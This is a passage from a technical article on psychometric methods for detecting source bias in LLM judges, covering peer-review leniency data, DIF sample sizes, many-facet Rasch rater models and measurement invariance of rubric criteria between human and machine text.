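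At ICLR, a conference that publishes its rejected papers too, the average ratings for 2024 and 2025 were as follows:

| | Human review | LLM-aided review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-aided paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-aided reviews were more lenient to all papers, but especially to LLM-aided ones, which looks like a clear case of bias by source. The extra leniency was an estimated 0.376 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.53) in a regression that controls for the paper's subject area.

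Most of the extra leniency that LLM-aided reviews showed toward LLM-aided papers disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers that had both LLM-aided and human reviews, the LLM-aided reviews were more lenient by 0.340 points for LLM-aided papers and by 0.244 points for human papers. The difference was only 0.096 points, with a one-tailed p-value of .058.

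LLM-aided papers gained more from LLM-aided reviews, but this may not be favouritism. LLM-aided reviews were about half a point more generous than human reviews to weak papers, and no more generous to good ones. LLM-aided papers were weaker on average, so they would have gained more even if the reviewers had ignored whether an LLM had helped write them.

To check this, Sharma and colleagues used one randomly chosen human review of each paper to sort the papers into four quality bands, then compared the remaining reviews within each band. The extra leniency within papers was 0.038, 0.082, −0.090 and 0.369 points from the lowest band to the highest, and none was statistically significant. They concluded that the apparent favouritism came mainly from general leniency towards weak papers.

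That explanation is plausible, but the test within bands is weak because the bands contained only 173, 66, 65 and 29 LLM-aided papers. If the gap between the two kinds of review has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across papers, the margin of error is about 0.2 points in the lowest band and 0.55 in the highest. A real preference of 0.1 points would be too small to detect.

A single review is also a very noisy measure of a paper's quality. Human reviewers scored LLM-aided papers about one point lower than others. If one review has a reliability of .4, more than half of that difference would remain within each band, so the LLM-aided papers and the others in a band would not be equally good.

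The regressions within bands showed significant extra leniency of about 0.5 points in the two middle bands, but they compare ratings of different papers, which may differ in quality. The within-paper comparison avoids this problem. Its estimates for the same bands are close to zero, with margins of roughly 0.36, so a true effect of 0.5 is unlikely.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews. At ICLR 2025, it was more lenient than human reviewers by 2.25 points on LLM-aided papers and 1.62 points on human ones, a difference of 0.625 points. Among accepted papers, the difference was −0.038. It was 0.025 and 0.015 at two other conferences, where nearly all the public papers were accepted.

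This pattern arises because GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. A reviewer who gave every paper the same score could not favour anyone, yet this method would show almost one point of extra leniency toward LLM-aided papers, because human reviewers scored those papers that much lower. Accepted papers of both kinds had nearly equal human scores, so there was little difference to misread as bias.

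The extra leniency that Sharma and colleagues looked for is what testers call differential rater functioning, which means that a rater's severity changes with the group the text belongs to.

### How many texts a DIF study needs

NAEP's guidelines call for at least 700 students in the larger group and 300 in the smaller. Zwick thought that ETS could probably relax its own minimum sample sizes if it improved its flagging rules. For graded scores, a standard formula gives the number of texts needed from each source:

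n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² ≈ 15.7 × s² / d².

Here d is the smallest bias worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation of the judge's scores among texts with the same source and panel score. The constants give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias of size d at the 5 per cent significance level. In the running example, s is about 0.53.

| Bias to detect (points) | Texts needed from each source |
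|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 112 |
| 0.1 | 447 |

Groups of 700 and 300 give as precise a comparison as two groups of 420, so NAEP's minimum sample size would be almost enough to detect a bias of 0.1 points here.

Yes-or-no criteria need more texts. The criterion in the Mantel-Haenszel example had a value of 1.81 but did not reach class C with 400 texts. If 1.81 were its true value, it would need about 1,100 texts for an 80 per cent chance of meeting the significance requirement. In the peer-review study, detecting extra leniency of 0.1 points would take nearly 1,800 LLM-aided papers with both kinds of review, again assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

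These numbers hold only if the texts are independent. If 450 machine-written texts came from only nine models, 50 from each, and differences between models accounted for a tenth of the variation, the smallest bias in favour of machine text in general that the study could reliably detect would rise from 0.1 to 0.19 points.

A large sample also makes an unreliable panel more likely to make a fair judge look biased. With 450 independent texts from each source, the standard error is about 0.036 points, so the false DIF of 0.2 points derived earlier would be more than five standard errors from zero and would look like overwhelming evidence of bias. The money would be better spent on a second rating of each text than on doubling the number of texts.

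## Rater models that estimate severity and source bias together

A DIF analysis needs a measure of text quality before it can test a judge. When many raters each score only some of the texts, a text's average score is a poor measure because it depends on which raters scored it. Rater models use the same scores to estimate both text quality and rater severity, and can also test whether a rater treats one source differently.

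Thomas Eckes's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) gives an example in which eighteen raters scored essays from an exam in German as a foreign language, on a four-level scale numbered 2 to 5. Raters 10 and 14 gave nearly the same average score, 3.48 and 3.45, but Rater 10 had read weaker essays. After the model adjusts for essay quality, their averages are 3.94 and 3.15, so Rater 10 was lenient and Rater 14 severe.

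### The many-facet Rasch model

Eckes used the many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre published in 1989 as an extension of a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A facet is anything that affects scores systematically, such as the text, the criterion or the rater. For text n, criterion i and rater j, the model is

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k.

P_k is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and P_{k−1} is the probability of the next score down. The terms on the right are:

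- **θ_n**, the quality of the text;
- **δ_i**, the difficulty of the criterion, or how hard it is to score well on it;
- **α_j**, the severity of the rater;
- **τ_k**, the threshold for a score of k, or how hard it is to get a k instead of a k − 1.

All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. At 0 logits, the two scores are equally likely. At 1 logit, the higher score has a 73 per cent chance against the lower one, and at 2 logits, 88 per cent.

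Suppose a text has a quality of 1.6, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.3, the rater has a severity of 0.5, and the threshold for a 5 is 1.5. The log-odds of a 5 over a 4 are

1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.7.

The odds of a 5 rather than a 4 are e^−0.7, or about 0.5, so if the text gets one of those two scores, the chance that it gets the 5 is one in three. With a rater one logit more lenient, the log-odds are 0.3 and the chance is 57 per cent.

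Repeating this calculation at every step gives the probability of each score, and those probabilities give the average score. If the thresholds for scores 2 to 6 are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3, the first rater gives this text 4.03 on average and the more lenient one gives it 4.68. One logit of leniency therefore raises the average by 0.65 points for this text, but by only 0.21 points for a text three logits better, because no score can rise above 6. A link that adds a constant number of points does not account for this difference.

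The scale needs a zero point, so analysts usually set the raters' average severity to zero. A rater with a severity of 0.5 is then half a logit harsher than the average rater in the analysis, who may be too harsh or too lenient.

Raters can differ greatly in severity even after extensive training. In Eckes's data, where all the raters had such training, their severities spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the span of the examinees' proficiency. The most severe and most lenient raters differed by 1.23 points on the four-level scale.

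### Severe overall but lenient to machine text

To test for differential rater functioning, we add a term for each combination of rater and source:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − φ_js − τ_k.

Here φ_js is the extra severity of rater j towards source s. Suppose a judge has an overall severity of 0.5, with φ equal to 0.8 for human-written texts and −0.8 for machine-written ones. With the thresholds above, two texts that both have a quality of 1.6 would get these average scores:

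| Rater and source of text | Total severity (logits) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Average rater, either source | 0 | 4.36 |
| Judge, human-written text | 1.3 | 3.50 |
| Judge, machine-written text | −0.3 | 4.55 |

This judge is harsher than the average rater across both sources combined but more lenient on machine text, so its overall severity does not describe how it rates either source.

A rater's severity can also vary by criterion. In *Judging the Judges*, a study of school writing presented in April 2026, a language model matched a human expert's overall severity but was more lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions.

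The φ terms only compare raters with one another, so like a DIF analysis they cannot reveal a bias that all the raters share.

Eckes ran into this problem when testing whether the raters had treated men and women differently, which they could have done because each essay had the candidate's full name on it. None of the rater-by-gender terms was significant. Women's essays came out 0.66 logits better, but this could reflect either a real difference or a bias common to all the raters. Eckes took it as real because earlier research had found that women write slightly better on average. There is no such settled expectation for human and machine text, and models change too quickly for one to last.

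### Who has to score what

Whether the model can separate severity from source depends on which raters scored which texts. Suppose that in the running example the panel had read only machine-written texts and the judge had scored only human-written ones:

| | Human-written texts | Machine-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | not scored | 4.2 |
| Judge | 3.6 | not scored |

The 0.6-point gap could mean that the machine-written texts are 0.6 points better and the two evaluators are equally severe, that the texts are equally good and the judge is 0.6 points harsher, or any mixture of the two. These explanations fit the scores equally well, and scoring thousands more texts in the same way would not help distinguish them. In the full example, the panel puts machine-written texts only 0.3 points ahead, so assuming equal severity would double their estimated lead.

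Testers call such data disconnected. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for Linacre's Facets software, explains that all the estimates in one disconnected part can move up or down by any amount without changing how well the model fits. The program still prints one of the infinitely many solutions. Comparing raw averages instead doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that all raters are equally severe.

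Suppose we fill one gap by having the panel also score the human-written texts, which average 3.9. The data are now connected, so we can compare the sources using the panel's two averages, and the judge with the panel using their scores for the human-written texts. But we still can't estimate the judge's source term, because that requires all four cells and we don't have the judge's scores for machine text.

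The judge therefore needs to score both sources, and so does each human rater whose source bias we want to estimate. *Judging Plans and Facets* describes an ideal design in which every rater scores everything, but notes that a much smaller set of ratings will do, with less precision, if overlaps connect all the examinees, raters and items. A judge can easily score every text, so in practice the requirement is to give human raters overlapping batches that mix the two sources. Relying on a single rater to connect the sources is risky, because any bias in that rater will distort the whole comparison.

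Winsteps also offers a remedy for data that are already disconnected: setting the average quality of the two groups equal. This is reasonable if people were assigned to the groups at random, but it is useless for comparing human and machine text because it assumes away the average difference in quality that the comparison is meant to measure.

Even in a fully connected design, each text has only one source, so the model cannot separate the text's own contribution to its quality from the source's. The usual solution is to leave out any general effect of source and include source only in the φ terms. The difference in quality between the sources is then the difference between the average θ of their texts.

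### Nine LLMs on a human hate-speech scale

Sachdeva and Boudol applied the model to hate speech ratings that 11,143 people gave to 50,070 social media comments. They answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the same questions about up to 5,990 of the comments. People wrote all the comments, so the study demonstrates the method but doesn't test whether LLMs treat human and machine text differently.

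Sachdeva and Boudol built one scale from the LLMs' ratings alone and compared it with the human scale. The comments fell in nearly the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.916, which might have been enough for a conventional validation.

They then fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimated only the LLMs' severities and thresholds. All nine LLMs flagged comments more readily than the median human rater, which counts as low severity in this study because a higher score means a more hateful comment. The severities ran from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. At each step up the scale, GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful answer were 1.2 times those of a person with a severity of zero, and Llama's were 3.6 times. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag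 less readily, and severity correlated at .52 with a general index of capability.

These severities depend on the prompt as well as the model. Reversing the question order made most of the LLMs less likely to flag comments, though the change was significant only for the four least capable. MiniMax M2.5's severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03 when it answered each question in a separate call.

Overall severity also hid large differences between questions. Of the 90 rater-by-item terms, 30 were significant. LLMs were more likely to apply the general label "hate speech" than their overall severity predicted, but mostly less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. About 88 per cent of both people and LLMs agreed that one comment about disabled people was violent, but 75 per cent of people also called it genocidal, compared with 11 per cent of LLMs. Sachdeva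 and Boudol suggest that LLMs read the more extreme questions literally.

Their analysis of whom the comments were about is the closest parallel to a test of source. They added a term for each combination of LLM and target group, just as φ is a term for each combination of rater and source, and 82 of the 126 terms were significant. All nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected.

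Those results show that the LLMs differ from human raters, but not necessarily that the LLMs are biased. The analysis treats the human scores as correct, so it would give the same results if people had been too reluctant to flag comments about Muslims. Many of the comments also had only a few human ratings, and noise in those ratings can create false differences between groups, as it does in a DIF analysis. A study of human and machine text that used a human panel in the same way would have both weaknesses.

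The thresholds should rise with each answer, so that "strongly agree" takes more hatefulness than "agree", but the LLMs' thresholds for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were in no consistent order. When two thresholds are reversed, the answer between them is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment. An LLM judge might similarly go from 3 to 5 on an essay scale and hardly ever give a 4, which would then not mark a distinct level of quality. Neither severity nor agreement would show this problem. The LLMs agreed well with one another on the violence question, for example, even though its thresholds were disordered (Krippendorff's alpha was .76). The remedy is to merge adjacent answers, which the people who built the human scale had already done for several questions.

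### Correcting human scores

The panel's scores need the same scrutiny. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed ratings that OpenAI published with a 2020 study of summarisation. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 19 sources, including several language models, the human-written reference summaries, and the first three sentences of each article. Two raters' scores for the same summary agreed moderately at best, with a weighted kappa of .31 to .50 depending on the criterion, where 1 is perfect agreement.

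The model had a separate set of thresholds for each rater, which makes it possible to detect raters who overuse the middle of the scale. These raters' thresholds are far apart because they give extreme scores only to very good or very bad summaries. Rater 10 was severe and gave middle scores unusually often.

Correcting for the raters changed the ranking. T5, trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average of the language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than all the other models and the human-written references. Severe raters had lowered the raw scores of one of these two models.

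This is a useful warning about raw averages, but the new ranking is less secure than it looks. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each source's summaries because they could not estimate a single model with source as a facet, probably because each summary has only one source. The separate models have different zero points, so comparing quality across them assumes that raters were, on average, equally severe toward every source. Any bias the raters shared against human or machine summaries would therefore distort the ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept.

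The data could support a better test because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, both human and machine. Fitting one model to all the sources, with source only in the φ terms, could show which raters favoured the human-written summaries relative to other raters.

### Separate models for people and LLM judges

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one model to human ratings of the machine-written summaries in SummEval and another to ratings by 17 fairly small open LLMs. The two models' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of only .37. The correlation rose to .69 when they kept only the three human experts and the seven largest LLMs. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a judge's scores hardly tracked those of SummEval's crowdworkers.

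They then measured what the rater models left unexplained by averaging, for each summary and criterion, the distance between the actual and predicted ratings. They call this average residual hardness. It is high when raters disagree in ways that quality, severity and criterion difficulty don't explain. People and LLMs mostly had trouble with different cases. Their residual hardness correlated at .09, and the correlation was no higher for the experts and larger LLMs.

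Part of that low correlation must be noise, because the average of eight people's deviations on one score is unreliable. The differences between criteria are more convincing. Checking whether a summary was factually consistent with the article was hard, meaning above the group's median, for LLMs in 75 per cent of cases and for people in 51 per cent. Judging coherence was hard for LLMs in 35 per cent of cases and for people in 57 per cent. A researcher with a limited budget for human ratings could therefore spend more of it on checking factual consistency.

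Separate models for LLM and human raters cannot show whether LLMs are harsher than people, because each model sets its own group's average severity to zero. Cong and colleagues also fitted a combined model as a check, and its residuals led to the same conclusions. A study of source bias would need a combined model and some human-written summaries.

### What to do with a judge that does not fit

The main statistic for checking how well a rater's scores fit the model is infit, which compares the rater's squared deviations from the expected scores with those that chance would produce. The ideal value is 1, and values from 0.5 to 1.5 are acceptable under a common rule. High values indicate erratic scoring, while low values indicate scores that vary too little, often because of a halo effect or because the rater favors the middle of the scale.

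Psychometricians have argued for decades about what a bad fit means. The Rasch model assumes that all raters respond equally sharply to quality. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, call this potentially unrealistic and give each rater a slope, known as discrimination. In a simple version,

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = λ_j × (θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k),

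where λ_j is large for a rater who separates good texts from bad ones sharply. This is the approach of general item response theory, which chooses a model that fits the data. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, similarly estimate a slope for each variation of a judge's prompt.

Rasch's followers object that slopes that differ between raters make it impossible to say which of two raters is more severe. Suppose two raters have slopes of 1 and 0.5, and their severities, the criterion difficulty and the threshold are all zero. For a text with a quality of 2, their log-odds are 2 and 1, so the second rater is harsher, but for a text with a quality of −2, they are −2 and −1, so the second rater is more lenient. Andrich (1998) makes the same argument about test questions, whose order of difficulty can depend on who takes the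 test. On this view, a measuring instrument has to give comparisons that hold for any group, and data that don't meet this requirement are not yet measurements. In *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, Linacre and Fisher compare a model that accommodates any data to a language that permits any grammar.

Their opponents reply that a good fit proves little. *Rasch still does not fit* cites a 1980 paper by the statistician Harvey Goldstein, in which another model fitted the same data as well as Rasch's but gave very different estimates of people's ability. In *Controversy and the Rasch model*, Andrich suggests that the two sides work from incompatible paradigms, which would explain why more data have not settled the dispute.

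When a judge fits the model badly, a Rasch analyst would treat the misfit as a fault to investigate, then rewrite the prompt, merge score categories or drop the judge. An analyst using a more general model would keep the judge and estimate its slope, so that its scores count for less if they barely change with quality.

The choice between a Rasch model and one with rater slopes can create or remove an apparent source bias. Suppose machine-written texts are one logit better on average, and a judge that ignores source has a slope of 0.5 while the other raters have a slope of 1. Compared with them, the judge will be about half a logit harsher on machine text than on human text. In a Rasch model with a source term, this difference will appear as bias against machines. A model with slopes can attribute it to the judge's low slope, provided that quality varies enough within each source to show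 that the judge responds just as weakly to quality differences there.

It makes sense to check any apparent source bias with a model that includes slopes before concluding that a judge favours one source. The Rasch standard is better for deciding whether to use a judge alone, because people who see a score of 4 will take it at face value, whatever slope an analyst has estimated. A judge with a slope of 0.5 would understate the lead of the better source, even if the judge had no bias.

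Both approaches define good scoring partly by agreement with the other raters. If 17 LLM judges and eight people score the same texts in one analysis, the LLMs supply most of the data, and the scores of a person who notices a flaw that all the LLMs miss may fit badly. Estimating a separate slope for each rater can make this worse, since several versions of one model will agree closely and so appear highly discriminating. Fixing the texts' quality at the human estimates, as Sachdeva and Boudol did, prevents the LLM scores from outweighing the human ones, but it assumes the human scores are correct.

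## Measurement invariance across rubric criteria

The rater models above give each rubric criterion the same difficulty for human and machine texts. But language models rarely misspell anything, so a machine-written essay may get a high grammar score more easily than a human-written essay of the same overall quality. Measurement invariance means that the criteria relate to quality in the same way for both sources. Psychologists test it with factor analysis, which infers an unobserved quality from how several scores vary together.

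The factor model for one criterion is

criterion score = intercept + loading × quality + error.

Quality has no natural units, so we set the average quality of human-written texts to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The intercept is the criterion score of a human-written text of average quality, and the loading is how many points the score rises for each standard deviation of quality. The error term covers everything that affects only this criterion.

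William Meredith gave invariance its standard definition in 1993. With X for the criterion scores and η for quality, scores are invariant if

P(X | η, source) = P(X | η).

In other words, if we know how good a text is, knowing who wrote it does not help us predict its scores.

A criterion that violates this definition has DIF. If a human-written and a machine-written text both have quality η, their expected scores on the criterion differ by

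(machine intercept − human intercept) + (machine loading − human loading) × η.

Unequal intercepts produce uniform DIF, and unequal loadings produce non-uniform DIF. Factor analysis differs from the earlier DIF methods mainly in estimating quality from the criteria themselves instead of matching texts on an observed score. This accounts for random error, but a bias that raises the score on every criterion in proportion to its loading will still inflate the quality estimate.

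### Four levels of invariance

Researchers usually test for invariance in four stages, each of which adds a condition to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal for both sources | What we can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria belong to which quality | Structure: whether the rubric measures the same qualities |
| Metric | Loadings | Relationships, such as how steeply quality rises with length |
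| Scalar | Intercepts | Average quality, as the model estimates it |
| Strict | Error variances | Average raw scores, if scores are whole points |

*Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that comparing scores in ordered categories, which include nearly all rubric scores, requires strict invariance. Many textbooks treat it as optional. Suppose two texts both deserve a 5.8 for grammar on a 1-to-6 scale, and the evaluator rounds to whole points. If the evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average score is 5.84. If it is 0.6, the average is 5.68, because errors can pull a score below 6 but can't push it above 6. Noisier scoring of one source would therefore lower that source's average when its texts are near the top of the scale.

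Tse and colleagues found that criteria with only two outcomes, such as items on a checklist of things an answer must mention, need strict invariance even for comparing the factor model's estimates of average quality. Only 13 of the 31 factor-analytic studies they reviewed had tested for it.

### How much one intercept adds to the total

Suppose an evaluator scores essays on four criteria, one of which is grammar. Suppose also that machine-written essays are 0.25 standard deviations better on average than human-written ones, and that they score 0.8 points higher on grammar than human-written essays of equal quality.

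| Criterion | Loading | Human intercept | Machine intercept | Human mean | Machine mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.925 | 0.925 |
| Organisation | 0.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.975 | 0.175 |
| Argument | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Originality | 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.55 | 0.15 |
| Total | 2.6 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 16.25 | 1.45 |

Machine-written essays score 1.45 points higher in total than human-written ones. The difference in quality accounts for 2.6 × 0.25, or 0.65 points, and the grammar intercept accounts for the other 0.8, which is 55 per cent of the gap. If the rubric counted grammar twice, the gap would be about 2.4 points and the intercept's share would rise to 67 per cent.

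Unequal loadings would distort the comparison less here. If the loading for argument were 0.5 for machine text instead of 0.8, the total gap would shrink by only 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.075 points. In the simulations in *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups*, unequal intercepts also distorted differences in total scores substantially, and unequal loadings only slightly.

As with any differential item functioning (DIF), the extra 0.8 points may not be the evaluator's mistake, because the machine-written essays may have better grammar. Someone still has to check the grammar and decide how much it should count.

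### Testing for invariance

The researcher first fits the factor model to both sources with the same structure but separate loadings, intercepts and error variances. The researcher then constrains the loadings to be equal across sources, then the intercepts as well, and finally the error variances. These models are nested, meaning that each is a restricted version of the one before, so none can fit better than its predecessor. If a restriction makes the fit much worse, that level of invariance fails.

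A chi-square test can show whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would produce, but in large samples it rejects restrictions over trivial differences, so researchers often look at two other measures. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the scores are unrelated, with 1 the best value. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, with 0 the best value. Under a common rule, a restriction fails if the CFI falls by more than .01 or the RMSEA rises by more than .015. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) attributes this rule to Chen.

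*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports an invariance test on questionnaire answers that a language model generated for simulated men and women. The CFI was .954 for the configural model, .953 with equal loadings and .932 with equal intercepts. Making the loadings equal raised chi-square by 37 with 19 extra restrictions, a significant increase at the 1 per cent level, but barely changed the CFI. Making the intercepts equal lowered the CFI by .021, about twice the .01 limit, so differences between the men's and women's average scores would be hard to interpret.

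Short rubrics provide few constraints to test. With three criteria, a one-factor model can usually reproduce the correlations exactly, so its fit is not evidence that the structure is right. With four criteria, the test of equal intercepts has only three degrees of freedom.

If a single criterion causes the failure, the researcher can give it a separate intercept for each source and keep the other criteria's intercepts equal across sources, which is called partial invariance. In the example, this would recover the true quality difference of 0.25. The alignment method automates a similar search across many groups by looking for a solution in which most parameters nearly match and a few differ a lot. According to Bratt, its inventors first suggested that comparisons are usually safe if up to 20 per cent of parameters differ, and later allowed more. In the example, one of the eight intercepts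 and loadings differs, or 12.5 per cent. That is acceptable for comparing the model's estimates of quality, but this one parameter still creates more than half of the gap in raw totals.

### Problems with scores for machine text

Machine-written texts often score near the top of the scale, which can make the loadings look unequal between human and machine texts. If quality and the scores texts would get without a maximum are normally distributed, the maximum multiplies the loading by the share of texts that score below it. When a quarter of the machine-written texts reach the top score, a loading of 0.8 falls to 0.6, even if the evaluator responds to quality in the same way for both sources. Factor models for ordered categories can correct for this, but only if enough texts score below the maximum.

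A second difficulty is that texts from one model are not independent. Pooling several models can also create a factor that has little to do with differences between individual texts. Suppose grammar and originality are unrelated among any one model's essays, but newer models are better at both. The two criteria will then correlate across the pool, and the resulting factor will mostly reflect which model wrote each essay. Treating each model as a separate group avoids this, and the alignment method can handle the larger number of groups. Researchers can find enough models to do this. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) gave a personality test to 244 models from 49 families.

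Halo effects are more troublesome because they can hide the bias that the test is meant to detect. If the machine-written essays' advantage in grammar raises their scores on the other three criteria, all four scores will rise together, and the factor model will attribute much of the increase to better quality. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used a separate call for each criterion in its main runs, but this cannot remove the halo effect if fluency biases the judge's score in every call.

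A rubric may also measure more than one quality. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that the five criteria in a rubric for consulting tasks probably reflect two or three underlying factors, though nobody had yet run a formal factor analysis. How the criteria group together can depend on the evaluator. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), experts' coherence scores correlated with their relevance scores, and their consistency scores correlated with their fluency scores. Two LLM judges separated the four criteria about as sharply as the experts did, but grouped them differently. Researchers should therefore test invariance for each evaluator, because a result for the expert panel may not hold for an LLM judge.

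### When language models take personality tests

The best-known failures of invariance between people and language models come from personality tests. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop using tests designed for people to measure traits in AI systems. As an example, they gave GPT-4 a standard 60-item personality inventory 100 times. Among 470 people, the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of .60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36 per cent of the variation in their answers. For GPT-4, the loading was .25, and the trait explained only 6 per cent.

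One limitation is that Sühr and colleagues compared loadings without running a formal test with nested models. Another is that they treated 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 people. Differences between runs may be more like one person's inconsistency than the differences between people that a personality test measures. They also had to drop 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

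Other evidence also supports the conclusion. In an earlier study, *Challenging the validity of personality tests for large language models* (2023), the same team prompted models to play different personalities, and the five factors found in people still did not appear. Models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports formal factor analyses of three models' answers to the same inventory, with CFI and RMSEA values far from acceptable.

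The data in all these studies were the models' own answers to a test. In text scoring, a model writes the essay and an evaluator scores it, so the personality results do not show that rubrics fail for machine text. There is also a better case that text scoring measures the same construct for both sources, because an essay can contain a contradiction whoever wrote it, whereas it is unclear whether a language model can be extraverted. Still, a familiar score may not mean the same thing in a new population, and this concern applies to text scoring too.

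### The nearest study of a writing rubric

No published study seems to have tested whether a writing rubric is invariant between human and machine text. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fits an item response model to 32,000 human and machine texts, but it treats AI detectors as the test-takers and measures how hard each text is to classify rather than its quality.

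*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) is the closest study of quality. Three Korean language and literature students scored six school pupils' essays and 24 essays by four models on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the pupils' 53.4, a gap of 18.35 points.

Spelling and other written conventions contributed 4.72 points to the gap and a suitable register contributed 3.47, which together made up 45 per cent of it. All 72 ratings of the models' essays had the maximum score for spelling, and 70 had the maximum for register. Because the spelling ratings do not vary, a factor analysis could not estimate a loading for spelling in machine text from them.

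The gap also depends on how the criteria are weighted. The rubric gave half its points to expression, while the official Korean framework the readers drew on gives it 10 of 45.

The pupils' essays outscored the models' average on four criteria, by 3.06 points for creative content, 1.18 for natural Korean phrasing, 0.75 for creative expression and 0.06 for avoiding repeated words. This pattern is evidence against scalar invariance with a single underlying quality, because if the intercepts were equal and every loading positive, the source with the higher average quality would lead on every criterion. Either the rubric measures more than one quality, or some criteria favour one source.

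The evidence is weak, however, because the readers agreed poorly about creativity and phrasing, and six pupils' essays are far too few for a factor analysis. The readers also guessed each essay's source while scoring it, so their guesses may have affected the scores. Park and Han claim only to describe these 30 essays. A proper test would need several hundred texts from each source and readers who did not know that some were machine-written.

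### Whether fair comparisons need full invariance

Researchers disagree about how much a failed invariance test matters. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) holds that researchers cannot meaningfully compare average scores for people and language models until they have shown scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered categories. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls such tests of models' personality scores "both trivial and irrelevant", partly because even groups of people often fail them.

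An older dispute about international surveys underlies this. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that many failures of invariance result from arithmetic. When countries' averages differ a lot on a scale with fixed ends, scores in some countries cluster near one end, and the correlations between questions change even if everyone understands them the same way. Machine-written texts with scores near the maximum fit this description well.

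Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories can deal with the ends of the scale. They also reject Welzel and colleagues' proposal to judge a measure by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts, because comparing those relationships between countries already assumes that the measure is comparable.

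For text scoring, Meuleman and colleagues have the better argument, because a judge's scores can rise with teachers' marks within each source of text and still be biased towards one source. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* makes the same point about surveys. It also agrees that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions.

Critics of the requirement also question the factor model, which treats the criteria as signs of one underlying quality, so that they should correlate. Bratt's counterexample is a survey that adds up units of alcohol, which works whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. A rubric can work the same way if its designers define quality as the sum of grammar, organisation, argument and originality. The extra 0.8 points for grammar in the example would then belong in the total, if the grammar really was better. Each criterion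 would still need its own check for bias.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke, as Bratt describes their position, accept that invariance tests help researchers understand their data, but deny that the tests can replace the non-statistical work of showing that measurements are equivalent. The example supports their view. Dividing each criterion's gap by its loading gives a difference in quality of 0.25 for organisation, argument and originality, but 1.85 for grammar. Partial invariance gives 0.25 because three of the four criteria share that value. Yet grammar could be the only fair criterion, with the evaluator marking machine text down on the other three. The average scores fit both explanations equally well, so choosing between them requires evidence about the texts.

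The choice between simple averages and factor scores sometimes matters little. Bratt compared the two as measures of trust in 39 European countries, using answers from 546,954 people, and found the country results practically indistinguishable. However, the simple averages could make the results look too precise. Bratt also showed that passing an invariance test does not guarantee that measurements are equivalent.

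Welzel and colleagues argue that averaging over many people removes the problem at the level of countries. Averaging removes random error, but it would leave the grammar advantage in the example at 0.8 points. A researcher could instead report how much the result depends on the method. In the example, the machine-written essays' lead in quality is 0.25 standard deviations if the model gives each group its own grammar intercept, about 0.48 if it forces all intercepts to be equal and weights the misfits equally, and 0.56 if we divide the gap in raw totals by the sum of the loadings.

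## How LLM judges score human and machine text in blind comparisons

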